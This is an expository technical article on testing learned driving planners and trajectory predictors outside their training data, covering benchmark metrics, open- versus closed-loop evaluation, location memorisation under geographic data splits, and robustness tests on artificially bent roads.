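# Testing learned driving policies on roads and in conditions outside their training data

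## What does it mean to validate a driving policy beyond its training data?

A driving policy is a function from what a car observes to what it does next. The observation may consist of camera images and laser scans, or of a bird's-eye drawing of the lanes and nearby road users. The output may be a steering angle and a pedal position, or a short future path. A policy that outputs a path is called a planner. A predictor is a model that forecasts where a vehicle will go. Engineers mostly use predictors for other vehicles, but a forecast of where a human would drive the car being controlled over the next few seconds is also a usable plan, so a predictor can serve as a planner.

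Validating a driving policy means gathering evidence that it will drive acceptably in the conditions where someone intends to use it. A learned policy gets its behaviour from recordings of specific people driving on specific streets on specific days. The intended use nearly always covers a wider range of conditions than the recordings do.

### How recorded driving becomes a policy

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded expert driving. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, and Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the standard statement of it. Take N recorded pairs, where $s_i$ is a situation and $a_i$ is what the expert did in it. Write $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

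$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell(\pi_\theta(s_1),\, a_1) + \ell(\pi_\theta(s_2),\, a_2) + \dots + \ell(\pi_\theta(s_N),\, a_N)}{N},$$

where $\ell$ measures the disagreement between policy and expert, usually as a squared error when the action is a number such as a steering angle.

The loss is an average over recorded situations, so it excludes situations absent from the dataset. It also does not account for the consequences of errors. An error of half a metre towards an empty lane adds the same amount to the loss as an equal error towards a parked lorry.

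### Three ways to leave the data

The mix of places, traffic and vehicle states from which those N pairs were drawn is the policy's training distribution, and anything outside it is "out of distribution". The phrase covers at least three situations that need different tests.

The car may reach a new place, as when a policy trained in one district encounters a roundabout that isn't in any of the recordings. In this case, the other drivers behave like those in the recordings, and only the shape of the road is unfamiliar.

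The traffic may follow other rules or habits. A policy cloned from driving in Boston, for example, was trained only on examples of keeping right, so left-hand traffic is outside its training data. Local customs can also differ, even at junctions that look ordinary. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes recordings from four cities and mentions double parking in Boston, a local pattern of precedence for left turns in Pittsburgh, and crowded pick-up points at casinos in Las Vegas.

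The policy's own errors may also take the car into a state that human drivers rarely or never reached. For example, the car might drift half a metre over the lane line on a street that the recordings cover thoroughly. Human drivers rarely did this, so the data contain few examples of steering back, and further errors can add to the first.

A move to a new city usually mixes all of these, which makes a bad result hard to interpret. Careful test design can separate them. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) flips recorded scenes from Singapore so that traffic keeps right, which removes the left-hand rule but keeps the new streets. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built pairs of simulated routes with the same street and traffic, then changed one thing in one route of each pair. For example, an animal crosses instead of a pedestrian, or trucks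 block the whole road. Across seven learned policies, the share of routes driven without a fault was on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the changed routes. Unfamiliar geometry cannot explain the drop, because the streets were identical within each pair.

### Why a low error on held-out recordings is not enough

The routine check in machine learning is to hold back part of the recordings, train on the rest, and measure the error on the part held back. If the split is random, a low error does not show that the policy will work in new places or under different rules and habits, because both parts contain the same streets and the same local drivers. Holding out whole districts tests the policy in new places, and holding out a city with different customs tests it on new behaviour. But no split can test what the policy does when the car drifts into states the human drivers never reached,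 because the recordings do not contain those states.

Testing is also hard inside the training distribution, because most driving is uneventful. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper behind a newer benchmark, reports that about 75% of the scenarios in nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, involve driving straight. A model can score well on these by extrapolating the car's recent motion. "Blind" policies that receive only that motion, with no camera images or information about other road users, have matched the best published planners on distance from the human path, even though they would be unsafe on a real road.

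A high error, however, is informative. In *Bench2Drive*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a blind policy of this type on a more varied set of simulated recordings. Its average error was 3.64 metres, and it then failed all 220 test routes. They conclude that open-loop error can be used to identify models that have not fitted their data, but not to rank those that have.

### Open and closed loop

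An open-loop test scores the plans a model makes from recorded driving. The model sees the next recorded moment regardless of what it planned for the last one. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, which moves the car as the model commands and generates the next observation from the car's new position, so the model's errors affect what it sees next.

A closed-loop test has to specify how other road users move. The simplest option is to replay the other vehicles as they moved in the recording. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that such a simulation quickly diverges from reality once the planner departs from what the human driver did. For example, a replayed car will drive into a test vehicle that has stopped where the human kept going. As an alternative, they control the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula for keeping speed and distance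 behind the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists are still replayed, because their behaviour is harder to model. Since all of these tests are called "closed loop", readers have to check whether the surrounding traffic reacts to the test vehicle.

Open-loop tests are still used because they are fast and repeatable. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that a closed-loop evaluation can take hours of computing per model and give different results from run to run. But only closed-loop tests put a policy in the states that its own errors lead to. They do not necessarily test it in new places, because they can be run entirely on streets from its training data.

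### What the usual measures count, and what they miss

**Distance from the human path** is the oldest measure, usually the average gap in metres between the planned and recorded positions over a few seconds. Any departure from the human's path counts as error, so a safe overtaking manoeuvre that the human didn't make scores badly, while a small deviation that clips a cyclist adds little to the error. In tests by Jia and colleagues, a planner named UniAD had an average error of 0.73 metres and completed 9.54% of routes, while DriveAdapter had a worse error of 1.01 metres but completed 30.71%. DriveAdapter also learned from the internal features of an expert model, so the comparison is not like for like, but a measure that ranks the two in the wrong order is still a poor guide. Across seven planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.36 between this error and the closed-loop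 score. A negative correlation is expected, since a lower error should go with a higher score, but with only seven planners this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

**Collision rate** counts collisions per mile, per scene or per route, but studies differ in which collisions they include. The *NAVSIM* benchmark ignores some that are not the test car's fault, such as those that happen while it is stationary. *Urban Driver* (Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues, 2021) counts all collisions and sorts them by direction. Its plain behaviour-cloned policy had 79 front collisions and 997 rear collisions per 1,000 simulated miles. Many of those rear collisions are probably artefacts of the simulation, because a following car in replayed traffic cannot brake in response to the test car. Collision rate also omits near misses and favours overcautious driving, since a car that never moves will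 not run into anything. Wang and colleagues compared eight planners, and SafeDrive, which had the best collision score, came fifth in closed-loop driving. They attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the scoring protocol they used for the comparison reports slowness separately.

**Road departures** are defined in two different ways. One is to check the car's outline against a map of the drivable surface. Scheel and colleagues instead record an "off-road" event whenever the car is more than 2 metres to the side of the human's path, which counts a harmless lane change and can miss a wheel on the kerb. Their cloned policy had 1,618 such events per 1,000 miles. A road-departure figure is of little use without its definition, since widening the limit to 4 metres reduced the count to 974 with no change to the policy.

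**Time to collision** is the number of seconds until impact if the car kept its current speed and heading. Benchmarks usually set a minimum and fail any plan whose time to collision drops below it. This catches near misses that a collision count leaves out. Because the measure assumes steady motion, it gives little warning of a pedestrian who is about to step out.

**Route success** is the share of routes that the car finishes within the time limit and without breaking a rule. Of these measures, it is the closest to what a passenger would care about, but it counts running a red light and hitting a pedestrian as the same failure. The driving score, often reported with it, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. In an example from Jia and colleagues, where the factor for running a red light is 0.7, a car that covers 90% of a route scores 90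 if it runs no red lights, 63 if it runs one and 44.1 if it runs two. On long routes, these multiplications make the score vary a lot from run to run.

### The recurring datasets and simulators

*nuScenes* (2019) contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, chosen for dense traffic and unusual events. It was built for perception, the task of detecting and locating objects, and planners can be tested on it only in open loop.

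nuPlan, the work of Karnchanachari and colleagues, is much larger, with 1,282 hours of manual driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, and a simulator that runs planners in open or closed loop. The planner receives the tracked positions of other road users and a detailed map, so a good result assumes good perception. The dataset leaves out night driving and heavy rain.

NAVSIM reuses about 120 hours of nuPlan with the camera and laser data attached. The model sees one real moment and commits to a four-second plan. A simulated car then follows the plan while everybody else moves as recorded. The model gets no second look, so this is still an open-loop test, though one that scores simulated outcomes instead of distance from the human. The result is the PDMS, named after a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model:

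$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1. NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for the time-to-collision check, and C for comfort. EP is progress relative to what a rule-based planner could safely make. A plan that passes every check but makes only 60% of the possible progress gets 10/12, or about 83 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. If the same plan leaves the road, it gets 0, and if it hits a stationary object, it gets half, about 42. The benchmark scores each scene and then averages the results. *S2Planner* (2026) rightly cautions against applying the formula to the published column averages, because an average of products is not the product of the averages.

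The *NAVSIM* paper also shows how much the choice of scenes matters. On the unfiltered recordings, a policy of holding speed and heading constant scored 79, against 91 for the human drivers. After trivial and badly labelled scenes were removed, the same policy scored 22 and the humans 95. The second version of the benchmark moves closer to closed-loop testing by adding synthetic follow-up views from positions where the car is shifted or rotated. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes these views as forcing the model outside its training distribution. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that the benchmark gives most weight to the views nearest to where the model's first plan would have ended. The views are generated before the test begins, so the car cannot move far from the recorded drive.

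Researchers run closed-loop tests of policies that work from sensor data most often in CARLA, a graphical simulator with artificial towns. Its images and traffic differ from real ones, so success in it is weak evidence about any actual street. Bench2Drive is a set of 220 CARLA routes, each about 150 metres long and built around one of 44 types of event, such as a vehicle cutting in. Its official training clips also come from CARLA's towns. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a leading score on these routes but acknowledges that they work more like a training benchmark than a strict test of unseen towns.

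### Matching the claim to the test

In safety engineering, the operational design domain of an automated driving system is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. A validation result has to support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A test supports that argument only to the extent that its environment resembles the stated one, and calling the test "out of distribution" can make the two environments seem more alike than they are.

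Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *SHAIL*. Their method learns to choose among simple speed commands ("reach this speed by that time"), and a safety layer removes any command that would lead to a collision if the other vehicles kept the same velocity. They used five recordings of a single American roundabout, with more than 750 vehicle tracks. In the "in-distribution" experiment, they trained and tested on the first recording. In the "out-of-distribution" experiment, they trained on the first four and tested on the fifth. The success rate, which measures only whether the car avoided a collision, fell from 77.7% in the first experiment to 64.4% in the second.

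Much of that 13-point drop most likely has nothing to do with learning and comes from harder traffic in the fifth recording. The rule-based IDM driver in the same experiment, which has no training data, fell too, from 66.2% to 56.3%. The simulator also kept the car on its recorded path and let the policy control only its speed, so the car could arrive at the wrong moment but could not drift out of its lane. Jamgochian and colleagues acknowledge that the vehicles were new but the roundabout was not. As a stronger test, they suggest training on several different settings and testing on an unseen one.

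## How can a test be kept free of roads the model has already seen?

Jamgochian and colleagues used a single roundabout, so the car had plainly trained on its test road. The same overlap is easy to miss in a dataset with tens of thousands of scenes from several cities. Training can store details of a particular place in a model's weights, such as where a lane bends or how far a kerb juts out, and the model can use them when it is tested there. This is called location memorisation, and it is a form of data leakage, in which test information gets into training. A score raised by memorisation overstates how well the model would drive on a new street.

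### How one street gets into both sets

Recording fleets drive the same streets many times. The whole nuScenes dataset covers only about 5 square kilometres. Suppose whole drives are assigned at random, four fifths to training and one fifth to testing, and three drives pass along one street. If one of them is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%, and the model has then already trained on that street. With more drives per street, the overlap becomes nearly certain.

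Assigning single frames at random would be even worse, because two frames taken half a second apart on the same drive are almost identical. The standard splits of nuScenes and of Argoverse 2, a similar dataset from six American cities, avoid this by dividing the recordings by time. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, point out that a split by time suits object detection, where the concern is that the same car will appear in the same position in both sets. But splitting by time doesn't keep the streets in the two sets separate, because the fleet returns to the same streets on other days.

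Safety guidance already treats shared streets as a defect. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) describe the independence property in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. They list data that come only from identical environments, "such as the same city streets", among the common violations. Later they suggest stratified random sampling or splits by time to prevent overlap, but neither method keeps test streets out of the training data.

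### The evidence from online mapping

Researchers in online mapping encountered the problem of test roads that also appear in the training data before researchers in planning did. An online mapping model uses current camera or laser readings to predict the lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around the car. It is meant to work without a stored map, so memorising the map of the test area defeats its purpose.

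Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, credit Roddick and Cipolla with the first geographic split of nuScenes, in 2020. They report that Yuan and colleagues later found overlaps of about 85% in the standard nuScenes split and 54% in the Argoverse 2 split, and that map models lost about half their accuracy once the overlap was removed. Lilja and colleagues separately counted the scenes within 5 metres of a training scene. On nuScenes, these made up 79.4% of the validation set (used to tune models) and 85.5% of the test set. On Argoverse 2, the figures were 45.0% and 41.9%. The two groups' figures for Argoverse 2 differ, presumably because they counted overlap differently.

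Lilja and colleagues then retrained several mapping models on splits with almost no overlap. The usual score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. A predicted line counts as correct if it lies within a set distance of a real one (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres are used). The score of MapTRv2, a camera-based model, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. Adding laser data did not prevent the drop on nuScenes.

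One of their smaller experiments makes it difficult to attribute a drop like this to harder test streets. Mapping researchers normally train on two nuScenes frames per second, but the stored map can also supply labels for the frames in between, because their positions are known. Using them gives about four times as many training samples, all from the same streets. The extra samples raised MapTRv2's score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, which tests on those same streets, but by at most 0.7 points on the geographic split, which tests elsewhere.

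The ranking of the mapping models stayed much the same on the new splits, but some conclusions about how to build them did not hold. The MapTRv2 paper had reported a gain of about 3 points on nuScenes from also training the model to estimate depth. Lilja and colleagues found no significant gain from this on the geographic split. A test whose roads overlap with the training data can therefore lead engineers to adopt features that help little on new roads.

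### Dividing the ground instead of the drives

In a geographic split, the designer divides the map into regions and assigns each whole region to training, validation or testing. Each recording goes into the same set as the region where it was made. A drive that crosses a border has to be cut. For nuScenes, Poh and colleagues cut such scenes in two and discarded any piece shorter than two frames.

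The regions need to be drawn with care, because a test set made up of one quiet suburb would be useless even if it shared no roads with the training data. Lilja and colleagues drew theirs by hand, aiming for 70% of the data in training and 15% in each of the other two sets. They kept every city in every set and tried to preserve the mix of residential, commercial and industrial areas, weather, and time of day. They also made a second, harder split that holds out entire cities. It tests transfer between cities as well as memory for streets, and it is useful to distinguish the two.

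The designer also has to choose a minimum distance between the sets. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, set the strictest rules among these datasets. Their dataset, KITScenes Multimodal, comes from Karlsruhe, Frankfurt and Sindelfingen in Germany. They drew polygons around areas with complex road layouts and assigned the recordings there first to the test set and then to the validation set. Test recordings must be at least 50 metres from any training or validation recording, and training and validation recordings must be at least 40 metres apart. They also removed a 60-by-60-metre box around every test position from the released maps, so nobody can train on the test answers. They are withholding the maps of a fourth city, Stuttgart, for future tests.

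Schwarzkopf and colleagues checked that speed, curvature and the share of stops were similar in their training, validation and test sets, though the validation set leans towards summer recordings and dry roads. They also publish 55 recordings that overlap with the training and validation areas. They keep these out of the mapping benchmark but add them to the 288 validation recordings for end-to-end driving, where a model plans directly from sensor data. If planners, like mapping models, do better on streets they have already seen, this overlap will inflate their scores.

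### What the overlap is worth to a planner

Poh and colleagues found that in the standard split of the first version of NAVSIM, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Deleting those scenes would leave about 1,260 of 12,146, too few for a balanced test, so they drew new regions in all four cities and gave each set its share of junctions, roundabouts, turns and drop-off zones. This reduced the overlap between test and training to 0.2%, all of it along the borders between regions.

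Keeping regions whole changes the mix of cities in each set. Las Vegas's share of the test scenes rose from 33.5% to 55.6%, and Singapore's share of the training scenes rose from 6.1% to 9.4%. If each version of a model were scored only on the test scenes from its own split, any difference in score would mix the effect of memory with the effect of different scenes. Poh and colleagues therefore also scored both versions of each model on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on these scenes, but the version from the original split had often trained on other drives through the same places.

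The test covered four planners. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and a laser scanner, and Latent TransFuser (LTF) uses only cameras. Both also learn to predict a map during training. DrivoR, the planner from *Driving on Registers*, uses four cameras and is not trained to predict a map. Ego-MLP is a small network that receives only the car's own motion and past path, so it cannot recognise a place and serves as a control. The scores are PDMS.

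| Planner | Original split, own test | Geographic split, own test | Original split, shared scenes | Geographic split, shared scenes | Change on shared scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.7 | 85.6 | 87.45 | 81.39 | −6.1 |
| LTF | 80.7 | 80.4 | 81.02 | 77.19 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.07 | 91.66 | 93.16 | 89.72 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.9 | 67.2 | 64.34 | 62.82 | −1.5 |

LTF lost almost nothing in the "own test" columns, but Ego-MLP gained 2.3 points there, which suggests that the new test set is somewhat easier and hides part of the loss. On the shared scenes, all three planners with sensors lost more than Ego-MLP, which lost 1.5 points. That loss shows roughly how much the change of training data lowers the score of a model that has no sensor input and so can't recognize a street.

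The average is not conclusive, because the original training set might simply be better. It is also slightly larger. To address this, Poh and colleagues sorted the 7,941 scenes by whether a training drive from the original split had passed within 5 metres in nearly the same direction. In the 6,769 scenes where one had, DiffusionDrive scored 6.9 points higher when trained on the original set than on the geographic one. In the other 1,172 scenes, the difference was 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 1.9.

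The advantage appears only in places the model saw during training, which suggests that the training set didn't teach better driving in general, since that would also help on unfamiliar streets. DrivoR shows the same pattern, with 4.0 points at visited places and 0.3 elsewhere, while for Ego-MLP the two figures, 1.6 and 0.8, are statistically indistinguishable. DiffusionDrive also gained about 7 points on scenes that only its original version had trained on, so training on the same street helped almost as much as training on the test scene itself.

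Singapore supplies 739 of the 1,172 unvisited places. Las Vegas, the city with the most scenes, supplies only 41, so the comparison is uninformative there. Unexpectedly, LTF did 2.8 points better at unvisited places with the geographic training set, but this difference disappears when about ten Singapore drives by one vehicle are excluded. DrivoR and Ego-MLP were trained only once on each split. Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and LTF three times on each split, and the advantage was larger at visited places in all 18 pairings of runs. The overall gap also reappeared on 3,859 further scenes that no version had trained on, where DiffusionDrive lost 8.7 points and LTF lost 4.8.

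Poh and colleagues found that the gap was largest within 2 metres of a training drive and consistent with zero beyond 5 metres. For these planners, the 50 metres KITScenes leaves between training and test sets looks more than sufficient, and a few metres of ambiguity in the border does little harm. Fifty metres may leave little margin for mapping models, which have to predict road tens of metres away.

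The 6-point loss came mainly from plans that failed outright. Most scenes barely changed, so the loss does not mean that the car drives 6% worse. DiffusionDrive scored zero on 5.4% of the shared scenes with the original training set and on 10.6% with the geographic one, and DrivoR's share rose from 2.7% to 5.5%. Leaving the road accounted for more than half of the loss for both models. Some of these exits were shallow. On a narrow street in Pittsburgh, the models trained on the geographic split steered a few decimetres further left than the others, ran off the drivable area and scored 0 instead of 98. The near doubling of complete failures is more useful than the 6-point loss for judging how often a car will leave an unfamiliar road.

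The four planners ranked in the same order, but the gaps between their scores changed. DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3 points on the shared scenes, and DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrank from 6.4 to 4.2. So part of DiffusionDrive's apparent improvement over LTF on the standard benchmark came from better recall of the test streets.

### Roads outside the camera's view

DiffusionDrive and LTF predict maps along with their plans, and these maps show more directly what the models have stored. About 65% of the map area in the shared scenes is invisible to the car because it lies outside every camera image or something blocks the view. Both models use input from a single moment, so they cannot draw on views of those areas from a few seconds earlier. A model without prior knowledge should map those areas clearly worse than visible ground.

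Poh and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the road by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and real road divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect prediction scores 1. With the original training set, DiffusionDrive scored 0.66 on visible road and 0.65 on invisible road. With the geographic training set, it scored 0.54 and 0.48. LTF scored 0.63 on visible road and 0.59 on invisible road with the original set, and 0.54 and 0.40 with the geographic one. The original versions of both models even drew lane centre lines slightly better on invisible road than on visible road.

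In one scene, the reference map lacks a piece of drivable area that the cameras show. Models trained on the geographic split drew the area, but models trained on the original split left it out, as the map did. This is hard to explain unless the latter had memorized the map of that place.

Removing the map task did not narrow the gap between the two splits when Poh and colleagues retrained DiffusionDrive and LTF. The gap stayed at 5.5 points for DiffusionDrive and widened from 3.5 to 5.8 for LTF. DrivoR, which never had a map task, still lost 3.4 points. Planners evidently learn locations from the driving examples alone. The quality of a model's predicted map is also a weak indicator of how well it plans, since the models sometimes drove well with a poor map.

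On nuScenes, the planner SparseDrive did worse at both mapping and planning under the geographic split. Its mapping score fell from 55.1 to 22.3, its average distance from the human path grew from 0.61 to 0.76 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. The tenfold rise in collisions started from a very low rate, and the two tests had no set of shared scenes for comparison, so the geographic split's test may also have been harder.

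### Driving on pictures from other days

*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) examines how well a planner could drive if it had only knowledge of the place. Its planner, MemoryDrivoR, is a version of DrivoR that receives records of earlier drives past the same spot instead of camera images of the test scene.

DrivoR summarises its four camera images as 64 vectors, which its planner uses. Löwens and colleagues computed these vectors for every training scene and stored them with the car's position and heading. During a test, the system looks up the stored scenes nearest to the car, as a nearest-neighbour predictor does, and takes up to 10 from within 20 metres, with at most one from any drive. A small network adds each scene's position relative to the car and compresses its 64 vectors to 8. The planner, after further training on these compressed scenes, then chooses a path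 as usual. It still receives the car's current speed, acceleration and route command.

Most of the memories come from drives several weeks earlier or later, so they can show a junction's layout and whether it tends to be busy, but not who is on the road now. The compression also discards some of the old traffic. When Löwens and colleagues trained separate networks to read the compressed vectors, the networks recovered the map about as well as before but recovered the road users noticeably less well.

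On the first version of NAVSIM, MemoryDrivoR scored 91.1 PDMS, compared with 93.7 for normal DrivoR with cameras and 72.9 for DrivoR with neither cameras nor memories. With only a single memory, the score was 89.8. Replacing the memories with a detailed map gave 86.6, so the stored scenes evidently contain useful information beyond the road geometry, perhaps how crowded a place typically is.

A car that cannot see current traffic should hit it more often than this. Löwens and colleagues attribute the high score to the test's design. Each plan lasts only four seconds, and the car's recorded motion at the start often reveals what the human driver was about to do. If the car is already braking and the memories show a crosswalk ahead, continuing to brake is a good guess. MemoryDrivoR also drives more cautiously than DrivoR where traffic is usually dense, which lowers its progress score (86.0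 against 90.0) but helps it avoid collisions.

Driving from memories instead of cameras works much less well where the car has to respond to what is in front of it. On Bench2Drive, the driving score fell from 61.0 with cameras to 34.7 with memories, and the share of routes completed without a fault fell from 30.5% to 9.5%. Every Bench2Drive route starts from a standstill, and MemoryDrivoR often stayed parked until Löwens and colleagues made it select its path by expected progress alone, which raised its driving score from 26.6 to 34.7.

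The comparison is cleaner in RealEngine, a photorealistic simulator, because it reuses NAVSIM scenes. In open loop on 14 of them, MemoryDrivoR scored 87.1 and DrivoR 86.6. In closed loop, MemoryDrivoR scored 72.3 and DrivoR 88.2, and in 21 safety tests with artificially inserted road users, they scored 28.1 and 53.8. But long closed-loop drives are not enough by themselves to separate the two models clearly. On a third simulator, HUGSIM, where episodes last up to 56 seconds and routes are mostly straight, the memory version came within about 4 points of the camera version.

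A geographic split would leave MemoryDrivoR with almost nothing to look up, but it would not fix this weakness in NAVSIM. A planner with cameras could still read the layout of an unfamiliar street and earn most of its score without reacting to other road users. A benchmark needs to keep test roads out of the training data and also make the test depend on current traffic.

### The dispute over Pittsburgh

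MemoryDrivoR looks up places in an explicit store. The two groups disagree about whether an ordinary camera planner carries a similar store in its weights.

Löwens and colleagues removed all Pittsburgh scenes from DrivoR's training data, then tested it only on Pittsburgh scenes in the second version of NAVSIM, which includes computer-generated follow-up views. DrivoR scored 39.0 when trained on all four cities and 42.7 when trained without Pittsburgh. In a similar experiment on Bench2Drive, removing two of the simulator's towns from the training data changed the driving score in those towns from 61.0 to 61.2. They concluded that memorisation of geography is "an unlikely primary explanation" for the performance of these models.

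Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment using only recorded scenes. On the first version of NAVSIM, DiffusionDrive's score in Pittsburgh fell from 85.8 to 75.0 without the Pittsburgh training data, and LTF's fell from 79.4 to 68.8. In the other three cities, both models lost less than one point. Poh and colleagues also scored the models on the recorded moments from Löwens and colleagues' test set, without the generated views. On those, DiffusionDrive lost 19.4 points in Pittsburgh and LTF lost about 16.

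The two experiments differ in more than the type of scene, so their results are not direct opposites. Löwens and colleagues tested only DrivoR, which Poh and colleagues left out of their repetition. The two groups may also have removed different amounts of data. Löwens and colleagues report that about 80% of the training set remained, whereas Poh and colleagues' counts come to 91%.

Holding out a city also fails to isolate the effect of memorised streets, because it removes the local building style and drivers' habits from the training data too. Losing any of these may lower a planner's score. Ego-MLP, which cannot recognise a street, still lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so some of the 11-point loss must have causes other than street memory. The geographic split isolates street memory better because all four cities stay in the training data.

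The absence of a loss is good evidence against memorisation only if the test could detect one, and there is reason to doubt that it could. DrivoR's score rose by 3.7 points when its most relevant training data, the Pittsburgh recordings, were removed. Unless those recordings were harmful, the rise suggests that scores vary randomly by several points, and Löwens and colleagues report single figures without intervals. The generated views may also reduce the benefit of any memorisation, since they show the street from positions that no training drive occupied.

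DrivoR's results on the geographic split count against the idea that it is immune to location memorisation. In Pittsburgh, its original version did 9.1 points better at places that a training drive had passed, and 1.4 points better at other places, which is indistinguishable from zero. The evidence for location memorisation on recorded scenes is therefore strong, and it includes results from DrivoR, the planner used to support the contrary claim.

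The contrary claim is more modest than it sounds, however. DrivoR still scored 89.7 on the shared scenes after training on other streets, so memory for places cannot be the main source of its 93.2. Both groups can be right if memorisation adds a few points to a score that comes mostly from what the cameras show. Another experiment by Löwens and colleagues is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. When they gave DrivoR the stored memories as well as its camera images, its score on the first version of NAVSIM stayed at 93.7. The cameras may already have shown everything useful about the place, or DrivoR's weights may already have held the information, since the memories came from the same drives it had trained on.

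It is still unknown whether memorisation also inflates scores on generated views, and Poh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. A modest first step would be to train DrivoR several times with and without the Pittsburgh data and report scores for recorded and generated scenes separately, with uncertainty intervals.

A decisive test would combine the two designs. It would train DrivoR and LTF, which need only cameras, on the original split and on the geographic split, then score them at visited and unvisited places under three conditions: the real photograph, a generated image from the same position, and a generated image from a shifted position. If the advantage at visited places vanished with the unshifted generated image, the rendering would be preventing recall, and the result of Löwens and colleagues would be weak evidence about real streets. If it vanished only with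 the shift, recall would depend on following the exact path the training cars drove. If it persisted in both generated images, the second version of NAVSIM would need a geographic split as much as the first. The obstacle is computing time, because each new scene takes one to two hours to reconstruct and the existing generated views cover only the standard test recordings.

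## How much worse do learned planners and predictors do in a new city or on a new road shape?

Planners lost 3 to 6 points of PDMS on a geographic split that tested them on new streets in cities from their training data. New road shapes and new cities cause larger losses. A new city changes so many things at once that the cause of a loss is harder to identify than when only the road changes.

### Bending a recorded road

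In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) tested three predictors, LaneGCN, WIMP and DATF, on unfamiliar roads made by editing familiar ones. All three were trained on Argoverse, a set of recordings from Pittsburgh and Miami. Each uses two seconds of a vehicle's motion, the surrounding traffic and the lane map to forecast the vehicle's next three seconds. In the original scenes, at most 2% of the forecasts left the road, and more than 90% of those cases came from errors in the map.

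The edit puts the vehicle at the origin, facing along the x axis, and moves every map point $(x, y)$ to

$$(x,\; y + f(x - b)).$$

The function $f$ is zero for negative values and $b$ is 5 metres, so the road is unchanged up to 5 metres ahead and shifts sideways beyond that. The shift follows one of three shapes: a single turn, two opposite turns in a row, or a continuous ripple. One of the single turns follows $f(x) = 0.002x^3$ for ten metres and then continues straight. The curve moves the road 2 metres sideways and leaves it pointing about 31 degrees away from its original direction.

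The test is only fair if a car could take the bend at the speed it was travelling. Tyre grip limits the speed in a curve to

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R},$$

where $R$ is the radius at the tightest point, $g$ is gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, which Bahari and colleagues set to 0.7. One of their rippled roads swings 12 metres out and back every 59 metres. Its tightest radius works out at about 15 metres, which gives a limit of about 36 km/h. If the recorded vehicle was going faster than the limit, they slowed its past motion before passing it to the predictor.

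A 60-step search in each scene chose the bend that put as much of the forecast as possible off the road. The forecast left the road in 66% of scenes for LaneGCN, 63% for WIMP and 82% for DATF. On the same task, a rule-based model that follows the lane centre within a car's physical limits left the road in 0% of scenes, so the bends were drivable. The learned models evidently used the map less than their near-perfect record on the original scenes suggested.

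Bahari and colleagues then trained LaneGCN for ten more passes on a mixture of original and bent scenes. This reduced off-road points by 40% and scenes with a departure by 30%, with no loss of accuracy on the original data. A 30% cut from a rate of 66% would still leave a departure in almost half the scenes. The improvement was also measured on the same family of curves used in the extra training, so it is weak evidence about other shapes.

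### A newer predictor with the same weakness

These models are several years old, but HPTR, a more recent predictor, has the same weakness. In *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on HPTR with 100 scenes from Argoverse 2, applying each type of bend 18 times at different strengths. In the original scenes, 1.5% of HPTR's forecasts touched off-road ground, compared with 66% in the scenes with added bends.

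Their own version of HPTR reduced this to 1.0% by limiting what the model can output. A program first searches the map for the directions in which the vehicle may legally travel, and draws a left and a right boundary for each, up to six pairs in all. The network then chooses a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 at each metre along a pair, and the path runs through the points

$$w \cdot \text{left} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{right}.$$

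Every such point lies between the two boundaries, even on an unfamiliar road. The network also predicts an acceleration for each moment, and a final step turns the path and acceleration into a motion that stays within a car's steering limits. The few remaining departures came from small errors in smoothing the boundaries.

The 1.0% therefore results mostly from how the model is built. The model did not have to learn to interpret unfamiliar roads because it relies on the map search, and a wrong map would produce a wrong boundary. Even in Argoverse 2, the search failed in 0.28% of scenes because of gaps in the map.

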